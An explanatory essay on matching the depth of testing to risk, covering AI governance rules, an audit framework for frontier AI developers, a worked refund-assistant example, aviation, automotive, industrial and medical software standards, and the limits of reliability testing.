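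Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact uses of AI. They must test before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, write an impact assessment, monitor the system in use, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer people a review or appeal, and invite feedback. If an agency can't inspect a supplier's model, it must test from outside, for example by sending queries and examining the answers. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the remaining risk. An agency that can't comply with a practice must stop using the AI unless its chief AI officer waives that practice. A waiver requires a written finding that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations.

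These rules specify who checks and who signs, but let each agency set the number of cases and the pass mark. They also exempt pilots of limited scale and duration if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should let people opt out of a pilot where possible, and should still apply the seven practices where practicable. The exemption makes early learning easier, but it depends on the product's stage and size rather than its potential harm, and even a small pilot of a diagnostic tool can injure a patient.

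Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what they did. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported compliance information for 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew or retired four others. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, although its own inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete. The Department of Energy had two deployed high-impact uses, including Microsoft's Copilot office assistant, and reclassified both as not high-impact, so it no longer had to apply the practices to them.

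The reclassification may have been correct, since an assistant that helps write documents is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But a single threshold gives an agency that is short of time a strong incentive to classify products below it. It also imposes the same requirements on very different products. The Department of Labor's only high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from records, is subject to the same seven practices as the Veterans Affairs tools that help doctors review colonoscopies. With several tiers, moving a product down one tier would save less work, so an agency would gain less from a lenient classification.

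### Canada, the FDA and Singapore

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers federal departments, has four impact levels. Departments answer a questionnaire about the system and the people it affects, and the score determines the level. The levels differ largely in how reversible and lasting a decision's effects are, from reversible and brief at Level I to irreversible and perpetual at Level IV. Departments must test for unintended bias at every level. As the level rises, they also need review by outside experts, and at the two highest levels a human must make the final decision. Like the American rules, the directive mainly increases independent review and human control as risk rises, and it sets no sample sizes or pass marks.

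In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance with a framework for AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The framework assesses model risk by combining two factors. *Model influence* is how much the AI's result counts relative to other evidence, and *decision consequence* is how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output is the only basis for deciding which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. Both factors are high because no other evidence is used and a mistake could kill a participant.

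The drug's developer then writes a plan to establish that the model is credible for that use, covering the data, the training and a test on independent data. A higher model risk calls for stricter criteria and more detail. The FDA lets the developer set the criteria but encourages it to discuss them with FDA staff early, so they can be challenged before the test. A product team can do the same by agreeing on its threshold beforehand with whoever will bear the loss.

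In May 2025, Singapore's media and technology regulator opened consultation on a draft starter kit for testing LLM applications. The kit groups tests by what can go wrong, rather than by tier. The risks it covers are invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of confidential data, and vulnerability to hostile prompts. Developers decide which of these matter for their application and what result is good enough. The kit therefore helps a team decide what to test more than how much to test.

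### Two research proposals

*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a matrix for companies that use LLMs in engineering. It combines three levels of impact with four levels of autonomy: the model may assist with what the user supplies, suggest actions that a person must approve, act while a person watches, or act with no oversight. The resulting four risk levels range from minimal, where normal quality management is enough, to high, which calls for comprehensive validation, fallback mechanisms and a structured argument that the system is safe.

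Two examples show how the matrix works. A tool that checks engineering requirements and suggests better wording has medium impact, because a bad requirement affects later work, but an engineer must approve each change, so the overall risk is low. A tool that tells people without legal training whether a law applies to them has high impact and full autonomy, because its users can't tell when it is wrong. Its risk is high, and Otten and colleagues suggest having a legal expert verify the answers.

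In the second example, a person reads every answer but can't judge it, so the system is effectively unsupervised. A simple count of human approvals would miss this. However, the matrix has no separate axis for exposure, one of the three factors in established safety standards. Otten and colleagues relate impact to severity and autonomy to controllability, the other two factors, and interpret exposure as how widely people use the tool. Without that axis, a team could easily underrate the currency error that costs a million customers 40 cents each. The framework also has no metrics yet, so a team can use it to decide that validation must be "comprehensive" but not to decide when it has done enough.

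*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, which grade the audit instead of the product. The levels describe how much confidence outsiders can place in an audit of a company that develops the most capable models.

| Level | Typical audit | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months of testing one system from outside, with limited internal information | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice |
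| 2 | Months of work, with staff interviews and reruns of some of the company's own tests | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years of monitoring with full access to models and records | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous verification that assumes the company may be trying to deceive | Entirely new methods of evasion |

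Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for such companies and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. They suggest higher levels where a mistaken audit would do more harm or the company has more reason to cut corners, but don't settle which companies need which level.

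Few product teams will buy such an audit, but they can use the idea that depth depends on what the checker has seen personally. In the shop, a manager who has a colleague rerun 20 cases and read the traces relies on the team's word much less than one who reads the team's summary, even though the test set is the same size. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding. For the shop, one such assumption is that staff approve every refund.

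### The refund assistant starts to pay

Suppose the shop now wants the assistant to issue refunds of up to €100 itself. Larger refunds and all refusals will still go to staff as drafts. About 150 of the week's 160 refunds are within the limit.

| Part of risk | While it drafts | When it pays up to €100 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A wrong amount on an employee's screen | A loss of up to €100 per payment |
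| Reversibility | Staff edit the draft | The shop has to ask the customer for the money back |
| Frequency | About 150 such refunds a week | The same at first, but more if people learn to exploit it |
| Chance that someone notices in time | Staff catch most bad drafts | Nobody looks before the money leaves |
| Acting alone | No | Yes, within the limit |

The pilot gives a rough estimate of the share of bad drafts that staff caught. They rejected 144 of 800 drafts and approved 656. If 3% of the approved drafts were wrong, as in the supervisor's sample, staff missed about 20 and caught 144 of about 164, or 88%. That figure covers bad drafts of every kind, and staff may have been worse at spotting overly generous refunds.

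Paying without approval would save staff two minutes on each of the 150 weekly refunds, or five hours a week. In return, the manager accepts an average loss of €45 a week. If a typical overpayment is €30, the formula gives 3 × 150 × 0.12 × 30 / 45 = 36 clean cases while staff check the drafts, and 3 × 150 × 30 / 45 = 300 once they don't, about eight times as many for the same assistant.

The shop can collect that evidence without risking money by having staff continue to approve refunds for two weeks while the assistant records what it would have paid. At 400 emails a week, this yields about 300 payments to check. The shop needs new emails because it used those from the pilot to find and fix faults. The supervisor decides each case before seeing the assistant's amount, which takes 25 hours at five minutes a case. Using the assistant would save that much time in five weeks. One overpayment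 would raise the number of cases needed to about 470.

This test can't reveal faults that appear only when the assistant controls the money. The shop needs separate cases for them:

- The payment system times out after sending the money, and the assistant tries again. The team tests this with a copy of the payment system that moves no real money.
- A customer who is due nothing on a €180 order makes two claims of €90 to stay under the limit.
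- A refund is due for exactly €100, or for one cent more.
- A customer who has already had a refund sends the same claim again and again.

The last case needs many runs as well as many wordings. If the assistant wrongly pays 2% of the time, someone who sends the email 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one payment. The shop should also have someone outside the team spend a day trying to get money from the assistant, because the team will probably try only the tricks it has already thought of.

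The €100 limit applies to each payment, not the total. If a faulty update made the assistant pay the full €100 on every claim over a weekend, the shop could lose about €4,300 before anyone returned on Monday. An alert on the daily total would help someone notice sooner, and the team should test the alert too.

No law requires most of this. Annex III of the AI Act does not cover refunds for household goods, and OMB's memorandum applies only to federal agencies. If an agency used similar software to decide on a federal benefit of the same value, it would have to presume the use was high-impact. In Otten and colleagues' matrix, the drafting assistant is low risk, like the requirements checker. Once it pays refunds without oversight, it moves to at least medium risk, where the matrix calls for explicit validation before deployment.

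### Stage and tier together

A team can combine the risk tier with the product's stage, from prototype to mature operation. In the table below, errors in the low tier are small and easy to undo, even when added up over all users. In the medium tier, they cause losses the organisation can remedy. In the high tier, they could injure someone, make someone lose a job, a home or a legal right, or do other irreversible harm. The worst plausible harm sets the lowest tier a product can have. Heavy use, errors that are hard to notice, and greater autonomy can raise the tier.

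The drafting assistant began its internal pilot in the low tier, although the shop did more than that tier requires. When the assistant starts making payments, it enters limited release in the medium tier. The table combines the schemes and calculations above. It is not a standard, and no regulator prescribes its numbers.

| Stage | Low tier | Medium tier | High tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | A handful of stored cases | 20–50 stored cases, with no access to real money or records | The same, plus cases for every hazard the team can list |
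| Internal pilot | Corrections by staff | An expert regrades about 100 approved outputs | At least 100 stored cases, a qualified person checks every output, and someone outside the team reviews the results |
| Limited release | Complaints and a small random sample | About 300 clean, fresh cases for each unacceptable outcome, and attacks by someone outside the team | A sample size calculated from the tolerated rate, independent approval, and a safeguard that does not rely on the model |
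| General release | Stored cases after each change | A weekly random sample, with results for each group of users | The same with larger samples, and an independent assessor who can stop the product |
| Mature operation | An occasional random sample | Fresh samples and new attacks at fixed intervals | A full reassessment at fixed intervals and whenever the use changes |

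## How aviation, medical and industrial software scale their checks

Engineers who build software for aircraft, cars, chemical plants and medical devices tied the depth of checking to possible harm long before language-model products existed. Under this rule, generally called the *graded approach*, they analyse what harm a failure could do, use the analysis to assign a level, and apply the checks that a standard lists for that level.

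The AI rules described above mostly omit the third step, but a team writing aircraft software can look up its obligations once it knows the software's level.

### Aircraft: levels A to E

Most new airborne software follows DO-178C, which the standards organisation RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE released in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *AC 20-115D* explains that DO-178C consists of objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that a developer has satisfied them. One objective is that the tests cover every high-level requirement.

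According to LDRA's *DO-178C demystified*, a briefing from a company that sells testing tools, the level depends on how severely a software failure would affect the aircraft and the people in it. Engineers analyse the hazards before they develop the system. They then assign levels to the subsystems. Software whose failure could bring down the aircraft is at level A, while an entertainment system is normally at level E.

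The counts in this table come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, another toolmaker's summary.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | As B, plus modified condition/decision coverage and a check of the compiled program |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | As C, plus every outcome of every decision |
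| C | Major | 62 | 8 | As D, plus every statement, abnormal inputs, and the links between components |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | Every requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

"With independence" means that someone other than the developer of an item verifies it. Other widely copied tables list 30, 18, 5 and 2 objectives with independence for levels A to D. The two counts differ by three at every level, probably because they treat one small group of objectives differently.

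On either count, moving up the scale mostly adds objectives at first and mostly makes the checking stricter at the top. The number of objectives more than doubles from level D to level C. From B to A it grows by only two, but 12 more objectives need an independent checker and the tests have to meet a stricter criterion.

Rapita Systems also lists a failure rate for each level, which for level A is at most one in a billion. This is a target per flight hour for the aircraft system, but DO-178C sets none for the software itself. Nobody could confirm such a rate by testing, because the 3/*n* rule would require three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The standard therefore relies on evidence about how people specified, built and checked the software.

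AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, which describes the previous version of the standard, explains that components of an aircraft may have different levels if the developer can show that they do not interfere with each other. This gives developers a strong reason to keep the dangerous part small and separate, so that less has to meet the strictest level.

### What coverage measures

Coverage is the share of a program's structure that the tests have exercised. To see how the three kinds in DO-178C differ, suppose ordinary code decides whether the shop's refund assistant may release a payment. The code pays if the amount is €100 or less (A) and the shop has not refunded the item before (B), or if an employee has approved the payment (C). The full condition is (A and B) or C, and the code does nothing if it is false.

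Three yes-or-no conditions have eight possible combinations. Four tests are enough for the strictest kind of coverage:

| Test | A: €100 or less | B: no earlier refund | C: employee approved | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Pay |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Don't pay |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Don't pay |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Pay |

*Statement coverage* requires every statement to run at least once. Test 1 achieves this alone, because it reaches the statement that makes the payment.

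*Decision coverage* requires every decision to come out both true and false, which tests 1 and 2 achieve together. But if the programmer forgot condition B and wrote code that pays when A or C is true, both tests would still give the correct result, and the shop would pay customers who claim twice for the same item.

*Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes in each pair. Test 3 exposes the forgotten condition because the faulty code pays when it shouldn't.

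A decision with *n* conditions has 2ⁿ combinations of true and false values, but modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) ideally needs only *n* + 1 tests. LDRA's *DO-178C & Structural Coverage Analysis* (2025) gives the example of six conditions, where seven tests replace 64.

A fault can still go undetected in the four omitted combinations. If the programmer wrote "either A and B, or C, but not both", all four tests would pass, but the code would refuse a small first refund that an employee had approved. Only a test with all three conditions true would reveal the fault.

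Coverage also can't detect missing code. If the shop forgot to add a rule against splitting one €180 claim into two of €90, its tests could reach full MC/DC without revealing the omission. DO-178C reduces this problem by requiring developers to derive the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests run. LDRA explains that code the tests don't reach may point to a missing test, a faulty requirement or code with no purpose. A team that writes tests just to run the remaining lines raises its coverage figure but loses this information.

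A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor, can add code of its own. At level A, the developer also has to verify any additions that don't trace back to the source code.

### Cars: severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) rates each hazardous event in a car by severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, from E1 for very rare situations to E4 for those that take up more than 10% of driving time. Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could.

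The standard combines the ratings in a table, but adding them gives the same result. A total of 10 gives Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D, the strictest. A total of 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. At 6 or below, the manufacturer's ordinary quality management is enough. The ratings below are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to justify each one for its own car.

| Failure | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Level |
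|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The steering locks at speed | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| The cruise control ignores its "off" button, but the brake pedal still overrides it | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | B |
| The powered tailgate opens by itself in a car park | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | None |

A failure that could kill someone can therefore be rated level A if the dangerous situation is rare enough. This is more lenient than the rule that any product that could kill belongs in the highest tier. But exposure describes the driving situation, such as an icy road, not how often the software fails, so a manufacturer can't lower the level by predicting that its code will work.

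The level then determines how strongly the standard recommends each method. For unit tests, it highly recommends decision coverage (which it calls branch coverage) from level B upward, but MC/DC only at level D. Higher levels also require more independent assessment. At level D, the person who assesses functional safety must be independent of the department that made the product, including its management and release authority.

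A manufacturer can sometimes divide a strict requirement between two parts at lower levels. A level D requirement can become two at level B, or one at C and one at A. If A counts as one and D as four, the levels of the two parts always add up to the original. Suppose the parking brake must never engage at speed. The brake's controller could reject the command above 5 km/h, and a separate circuit could cut power to the brake's motor above the same speed. Each part could then meet level B, but the team would still have to integrate and test the combination to level D.

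The division is valid only if one fault can't defeat both parts. If the controller and the circuit use the same speed sensor, a broken sensor disables both protections. The shop could easily make the same mistake. If the order record contained the wrong price, the model that proposes a refund and the code check that caps it at the price paid would both go wrong.

### Industrial systems: levels tied to failure rates

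IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, which ISO 26262 adapts for cars. IEC 61508 defines four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs) by how often a safety function may fail dangerously. For a function that has to act about once a year or less, such as an emergency shut-off, the measure is the chance that it fails when needed. For one that acts more often or continuously, it is the number of dangerous failures per hour.

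| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean demands needed to show the first limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 1 million | 300 |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10 million | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100 million | 30,000 |

The last column applies the 3/*n* rule at 95% confidence.

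The required level depends on how much the function must reduce the risk. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and the plant's owner will tolerate at most one rupture every 20,000 years. The shut-off may then fail at most once in 2,000 demands, which corresponds to SIL 3. The shop used the same method to derive the refund assistant's error limit from a tolerated loss.

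Engineers can estimate such rates for hardware from records of how often valves and sensors break. Software fails when it meets a situation that its makers handled wrongly, not because it wears out, and there is rarely a comparable record. Testing could plausibly establish SIL 1 or 2 for a shut-off, but showing that software meets the hourly limit for SIL 4 would take about 34,000 years of operation without a failure.

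The software part of IEC 61508 therefore lists techniques and marks each one as recommended or highly recommended at each level. A new specification refers to the 2010 edition of this part, according to DIN (2026), the German standards body. In that edition, MC/DC becomes highly recommended only at SIL 4, as do formal methods, which use mathematics to specify software precisely or prove properties of it. A developer that leaves out a highly recommended technique has to explain why. The standard also requires the safety assessment to be more independent at each level. An independent person can carry it out at SIL 1, while SIL 4 requires an independent organisation.

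The target failure rate determines which techniques the developer uses, but using them doesn't prove that the software achieves that rate. The committee that wrote the tables matched techniques to rates by judgment.

### Medical software: three classes or two

IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, covers the development of medical device software. Software is class A if its failure can't injure anyone, class B if it could cause a non-serious injury, and class C if it could cause serious injury or death. When assigning a class, a manufacturer may consider safeguards outside the software, such as a valve that limits a dose.

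All three classes need requirements and tests of the finished system. Class B adds a documented architecture and checks of individual software units. Class C adds a documented detailed design, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026).

A draft second edition would replace the three classes with two levels of process rigor. Level I roughly corresponds to class A, and level II covers classes B and C. According to *Medical device software*, a summary of the draft by the British standards body BSI, an assessor would judge conformity against the processes and tasks required for the software's level. The draft also covers health software that is not a medical device, such as hospital information systems.

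The new edition was still a draft in late October 2026, and publication may be years away. In July, the Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical devices, reported that the working group had received just under 1,500 comments on its first committee draft and was about to issue a second. The institute expected a final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. But Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* dates the start of the final draft stage to May 2026. The Johner Institute's dates are more credible, because a committee that was about to issue a second committee draft in July can't have reached the final stage in May. An earlier attempt at a second edition failed for lack of consensus, according to Christian Kaestner, a member of the drafting team quoted in Jama Software's webinar recap *IEC 62304 Edition 2*.

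The main reason to have fewer levels is simplicity. IntuitionLabs argues that merging B and C removes disputes about whether a possible injury counts as serious. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) adds that two levels fit better with IEC 81001-5-1, a security standard for health software.

A third explanation, that the change was made to align the standard with FDA guidance, is doubtful. Mannion (2025) describes it that way in *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, but Kaestner and Furlong, in *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*, state that the standard is not aligned with any particular regulator's guidance. The FDA also uses two levels of documentation for device software, but the resemblance may not have been intended.

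Mannion objects that the change effectively moves all class B software into class C. A company whose software could cause only minor injuries would have to produce many more documents, and Mannion advises such companies to start working to class C requirements now. Kaestner himself questions whether two levels will be simpler. Some members of the German committee have discussed letting manufacturers recreate something like classes B and C within level II by describing the difference in their development plans. That would preserve the existing gradation, but each manufacturer would write its own version.

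If level II requires all the work of class C, manufacturers whose software falls near the remaining boundary, between levels I and II, will have more reason to argue for level I. US agencies have a similar incentive to classify their AI uses below the single high-impact threshold.

The draft would partly allow manufacturers to make that argument. When they assign a class to software under the present edition, they must assume that it will fail. Kaestner and Furlong explain that the draft distinguishes defects from failures. Manufacturers would still have to assume that the software contains defects, but could assign a lower likelihood to the resulting failures if they can justify doing so. Software would qualify for level I if it is very unlikely to contribute to harm or if the harm would be negligible, though this wording may change.

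This is reasonable if the justification rests on something outside the software, such as a nurse who checks every dose, but circular if it rests on the manufacturer's confidence in its own code. The draft protects against this in one way, by requiring a manufacturer that can't quantify the likelihood to assume the highest level.

Some requirements would become stricter at both levels. Manufacturers would have to plan the architecture even at level I, document their verification methods, and record how independent the checkers were.

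### Factory software: when testers can work without a script

The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) covers the software that manufacturers use to make medical devices and manage their quality, such as a program that controls a production process or tracks complaints. It explicitly includes AI tools used for these purposes but does not cover the software inside a device. Its recommendations are not binding, but manufacturers are legally required to validate the software it covers.

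The FDA divides software functions into two groups according to whether they pose a high process risk, meaning that their failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. Manufacturers should consider foreseeable failures, such as a power cut, even if they are unlikely. The FDA acknowledges that risk lies on a spectrum, but it uses two groups because it is mainly concerned with high-risk functions. The amount of checking for those functions should still depend on how badly the device could hurt someone.

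One pair of examples closely resembles the shop's change from drafts to payments. In the first, a program orders materials and has them delivered to the production line, where a qualified person checks them before use. A wrong delivery is a quality problem, but the person should reject it, so the process risk is not high. In the second, the program also checks the materials and no person does, so the same kind of fault creates high process risk.

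The first example assumes that the person will notice. The shop tested that assumption during its pilot and found that staff caught about 88% of bad drafts. A manufacturer that tests less because someone checks the output should measure how often that person catches errors.

For high process risk, the FDA suggests scripted testing, in which someone writes down the test cases beforehand. In its most robust form, the script includes step-by-step instructions and expected results. Where process risk is not high, the FDA suggests unscripted methods:

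- In *scenario testing*, the tester works through realistic sequences of use.
- In *error guessing*, the tester looks for faults that past failures make likely.
- In *exploratory testing*, the tester invents each test in response to what the previous ones revealed.

These are suggestions, and the FDA notes that unscripted testing may sometimes suit a high-risk function better. An experienced tester can follow up on odd behavior that a script's author didn't anticipate. Conversely, a manufacturer may find it cheaper to automate scripted tests of a low-risk function.

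Testers still keep a record when they test without a script. In the FDA's example, a manufacturer uses a spreadsheet to graph faulty products for monitoring, while other inspections stop those products from leaving the factory. The tester checks whether users can create, read, update and delete an analysis. When the tester accidentally types text into a number field, the row shows an error. The manufacturer restricts the field to numbers, and the tester repeats the test. The record includes the intended use, the risk analysis, the version, the test goals and their results, the fault and its repair, a conclusion, the date and the tester's name.

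This is similar to the vibe checks that many AI product teams already do. The main additions are goals with pass criteria and a page of notes, which take minutes to write. A team with a low-risk product could adopt this practice without building any infrastructure.

The FDA also tries to prevent unnecessary work. It recommends that manufacturers use the software's own logs instead of screenshots and paper copies, and it allows them to rely partly on a supplier's tests and to assess each function separately. For example, a spreadsheet that only stores temperature readings may need only a check of the supplier and a correct installation. If the manufacturer adds a formula that judges whether the process is working properly, the formula may need its own validation.

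### What each scheme scales

All five schemes demand more as the possible harm grows, but they increase different things.

| Scheme | Number of checks | Strictness of method | Independence | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (aircraft) | From 0 to 71 objectives | From covering requirements to MC/DC | Rises most at levels B and A | More test documents at each level |
| ISO 26262 (cars) | Similar tasks at levels A to D | Stronger recommendations for demanding methods | Up to a separate department | Largely the same kinds of document |
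| IEC 61508 (industry) | More techniques at higher levels | Up to MC/DC and formal methods | From another person to another organisation | Reasons for omitting a highly recommended technique |
| IEC 62304 (medical devices) | More tasks in classes B and C | Extra criteria for units in class C | The draft would require a record of it at both levels | Architecture from class B, detailed design in class C |
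| FDA guidance (device production) | The manufacturer decides | From unscripted to scripted tests | Independent review of scripted test plans where appropriate | From a summary to a result for every test case |

The schemes put the extra effort into finding untested parts of the program and unstated requirements. None relies mainly on running more randomly chosen cases, which is how the refund assistant was cleared to make payments. Conventional software usually gives the same output for the same input and state, so repeating a passed test adds little. A product built on a language model also needs statistical testing, because its results vary between runs.

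Independence is the easiest of the four for a small team to copy. The shop can't hire a separate organisation, but it can ask a developer from another team to write tests for the payment rule using the written refund policy, without looking at the code. That would take perhaps a morning, and someone who starts from the policy might well ask what happens when a customer splits a claim.

The shop can also grade each part of the product separately, as the FDA and the aviation standard do. The wording of a reply needs only exploratory testing and a note of what the tester found. The code that releases money is short, has definite right answers and can do the most damage, so it should get full MC/DC and an independent reviewer. Testing the whole assistant to that standard would cost far more, and the model's part of the work has no list of conditions to cover.

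## Whether graded checking works, and whether it carries over to AI

The argument for the graded approach has four premises:

1. People can judge how much harm a failure could do before the product is in use.
2. More rigorous checking leads to fewer dangerous failures.
3. The prescribed checks can find the faults that the product is likely to have.
4. People go on using the product for the purpose its makers analysed.

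The first two are open to doubt even for conventional software. The other two are much weaker for a product built on a language model.

### Judging severity in advance: the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they tend to push the nose up when the aircraft is already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS shortly after take-off. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

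According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two categories below catastrophic. Boeing based this rating on its expectation that pilots would notice the movement at once, correct it with the ordinary controls and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, including a response within about three seconds.

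Boeing had pilots try the failure in a simulator, but the simulation only moved the stabilizer. It left out the other effects of a bad sensor, so pilots on the real flights had several problems to diagnose at once, including a shaking control column and warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The day before the first crash, another crew met the same fault in the same aircraft and took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to identify it and switch off the automatic trim. The next crew never identified it, and MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes.

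The design also changed after the first analysis. MCAS could originally move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabilizer could move about 4.2 degrees in total in the nose-down direction, so it would take two uncorrected activations to reach the end of its range, instead of seven. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes a "relatively benign" system that became "much more aggressive". Pilots assessed the hazard again in a simulator, and Boeing kept the same rating.

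The rating determined how reliable the inputs to MCAS had to be. A "major" failure is allowed up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and one sensor was enough to meet that limit. A "hazardous" failure, one category higher, must be a hundred times rarer, which generally takes two sensors. The higher rating would also have required Boeing to analyse in detail how single faults could spread.

MCAS met its specification, so stricter tests of its code would probably have confirmed that the code was correct. The mistake was in the harm analysis, which all the later checking depended on.

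Investigators disagree about why that analysis was so narrow. In its final report, the House Transportation Committee partly blames the decision to certify the MAX as a version of an existing aircraft, which led designers to treat MCAS as a small addition. A committee set up by the Secretary of Transportation asked a range of experts whether certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would have brought more scrutiny, and all said no. The House committee's own account of the Boeing 787 partly supports these experts. Boeing certified the 787 as a new aircraft, yet its safety assessment did not consider the most severe effects of a battery fire.

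Two bad assessments don't show how often such ratings are wrong, because nobody investigates a rating that turned out to be right. Setting aside dishonesty and regulators captured by industry, Strigini (2025) says in a talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are improbable enough "are so often wrong". An honest team can make Boeing's mistake of assuming that a person will step in.

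The refund shop measured how often its staff caught bad drafts only in two ordinary weeks. Staff may catch far fewer of them after Christmas, when they face three times as many emails. If the risk tier depends on their attention, the shop should repeat the measurement in a busy week.

### Whether more rigor means fewer failures

The obvious way to check this premise would be to compare the failure rates of software at different levels. For the most dangerous software, nobody can measure those rates. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take. The two NASA researchers considered a program that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times as strict as one failure per billion hours. The average time between failures is then

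10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours.

Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure would still give a very imprecise estimate.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates what failure-free operation implies about future reliability. If a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and the testers began with no opinion about its failure rate, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t* / (*t* + *s*). After a year without failure, the program therefore has a one in two chance of running for another year without failing, and a one in 1,001 chance of running for another thousand years without failing.

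Testers also repair faults as they find them, and engineers have tried to save time by using a *reliability growth model*, which fits a curve to the failure rates after each repair and extrapolates. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth, and on the fitted curve each repair removed about three quarters of the remaining failures. A flight-control program that processes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in ten hours, so its limit per input is 10⁻⁹ / 360,000, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The model predicted that the tested program would reach this limit after 23 repairs, but that the last of those faults would take 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, the predicted wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

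Redundancy is another possible solution, but its benefit depends on whether failures are independent. If two separately written programs each failed once in 10,000 inputs, and did so independently, they would fail together only once in 100 million. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can establish this independence at such low rates, and that experiments with separately written versions give reason to doubt it. The same objection applies to using a second language model to check the first. Both may misread the same ambiguous email, so a team can't multiply their error rates unless it has measured how often they fail together.

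These results make it hard to verify that the strictest levels achieve what they are meant to. *Software for Dependable Systems*, a 2007 report by the US National Research Council, found little evidence that following a prescribed process makes software dependable. For example, MC/DC, the coverage criterion for level A aircraft software, is very expensive, but studies had not yet confirmed its benefits. The report recommended that developers instead make explicit claims about each system and support them with direct evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validation at its strictest level, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

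Defenders of graded checking can point to aviation's safety record. In 2019, JATR reported a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, and one passenger death on US airlines in more than ten years. Aircraft came to depend on software for more and more functions during this time, so the record could not have been this good if dangerous software failures had been common.

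However, the record reflects everything that aviation does for safety, including pilot training, maintenance, spare equipment and accident investigation, so we can't tell from it how much the extra objectives at level A add to those at level B. Bishop notes in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing cannot show a low enough failure rate for avionics. The software may not need such a low rate if crews and other equipment stop most of its failures from causing accidents, and if the manufacturer repairs each fault in every aircraft once it appears. That would explain the good record, but it would also mean that the strictest checks contributed less to it.

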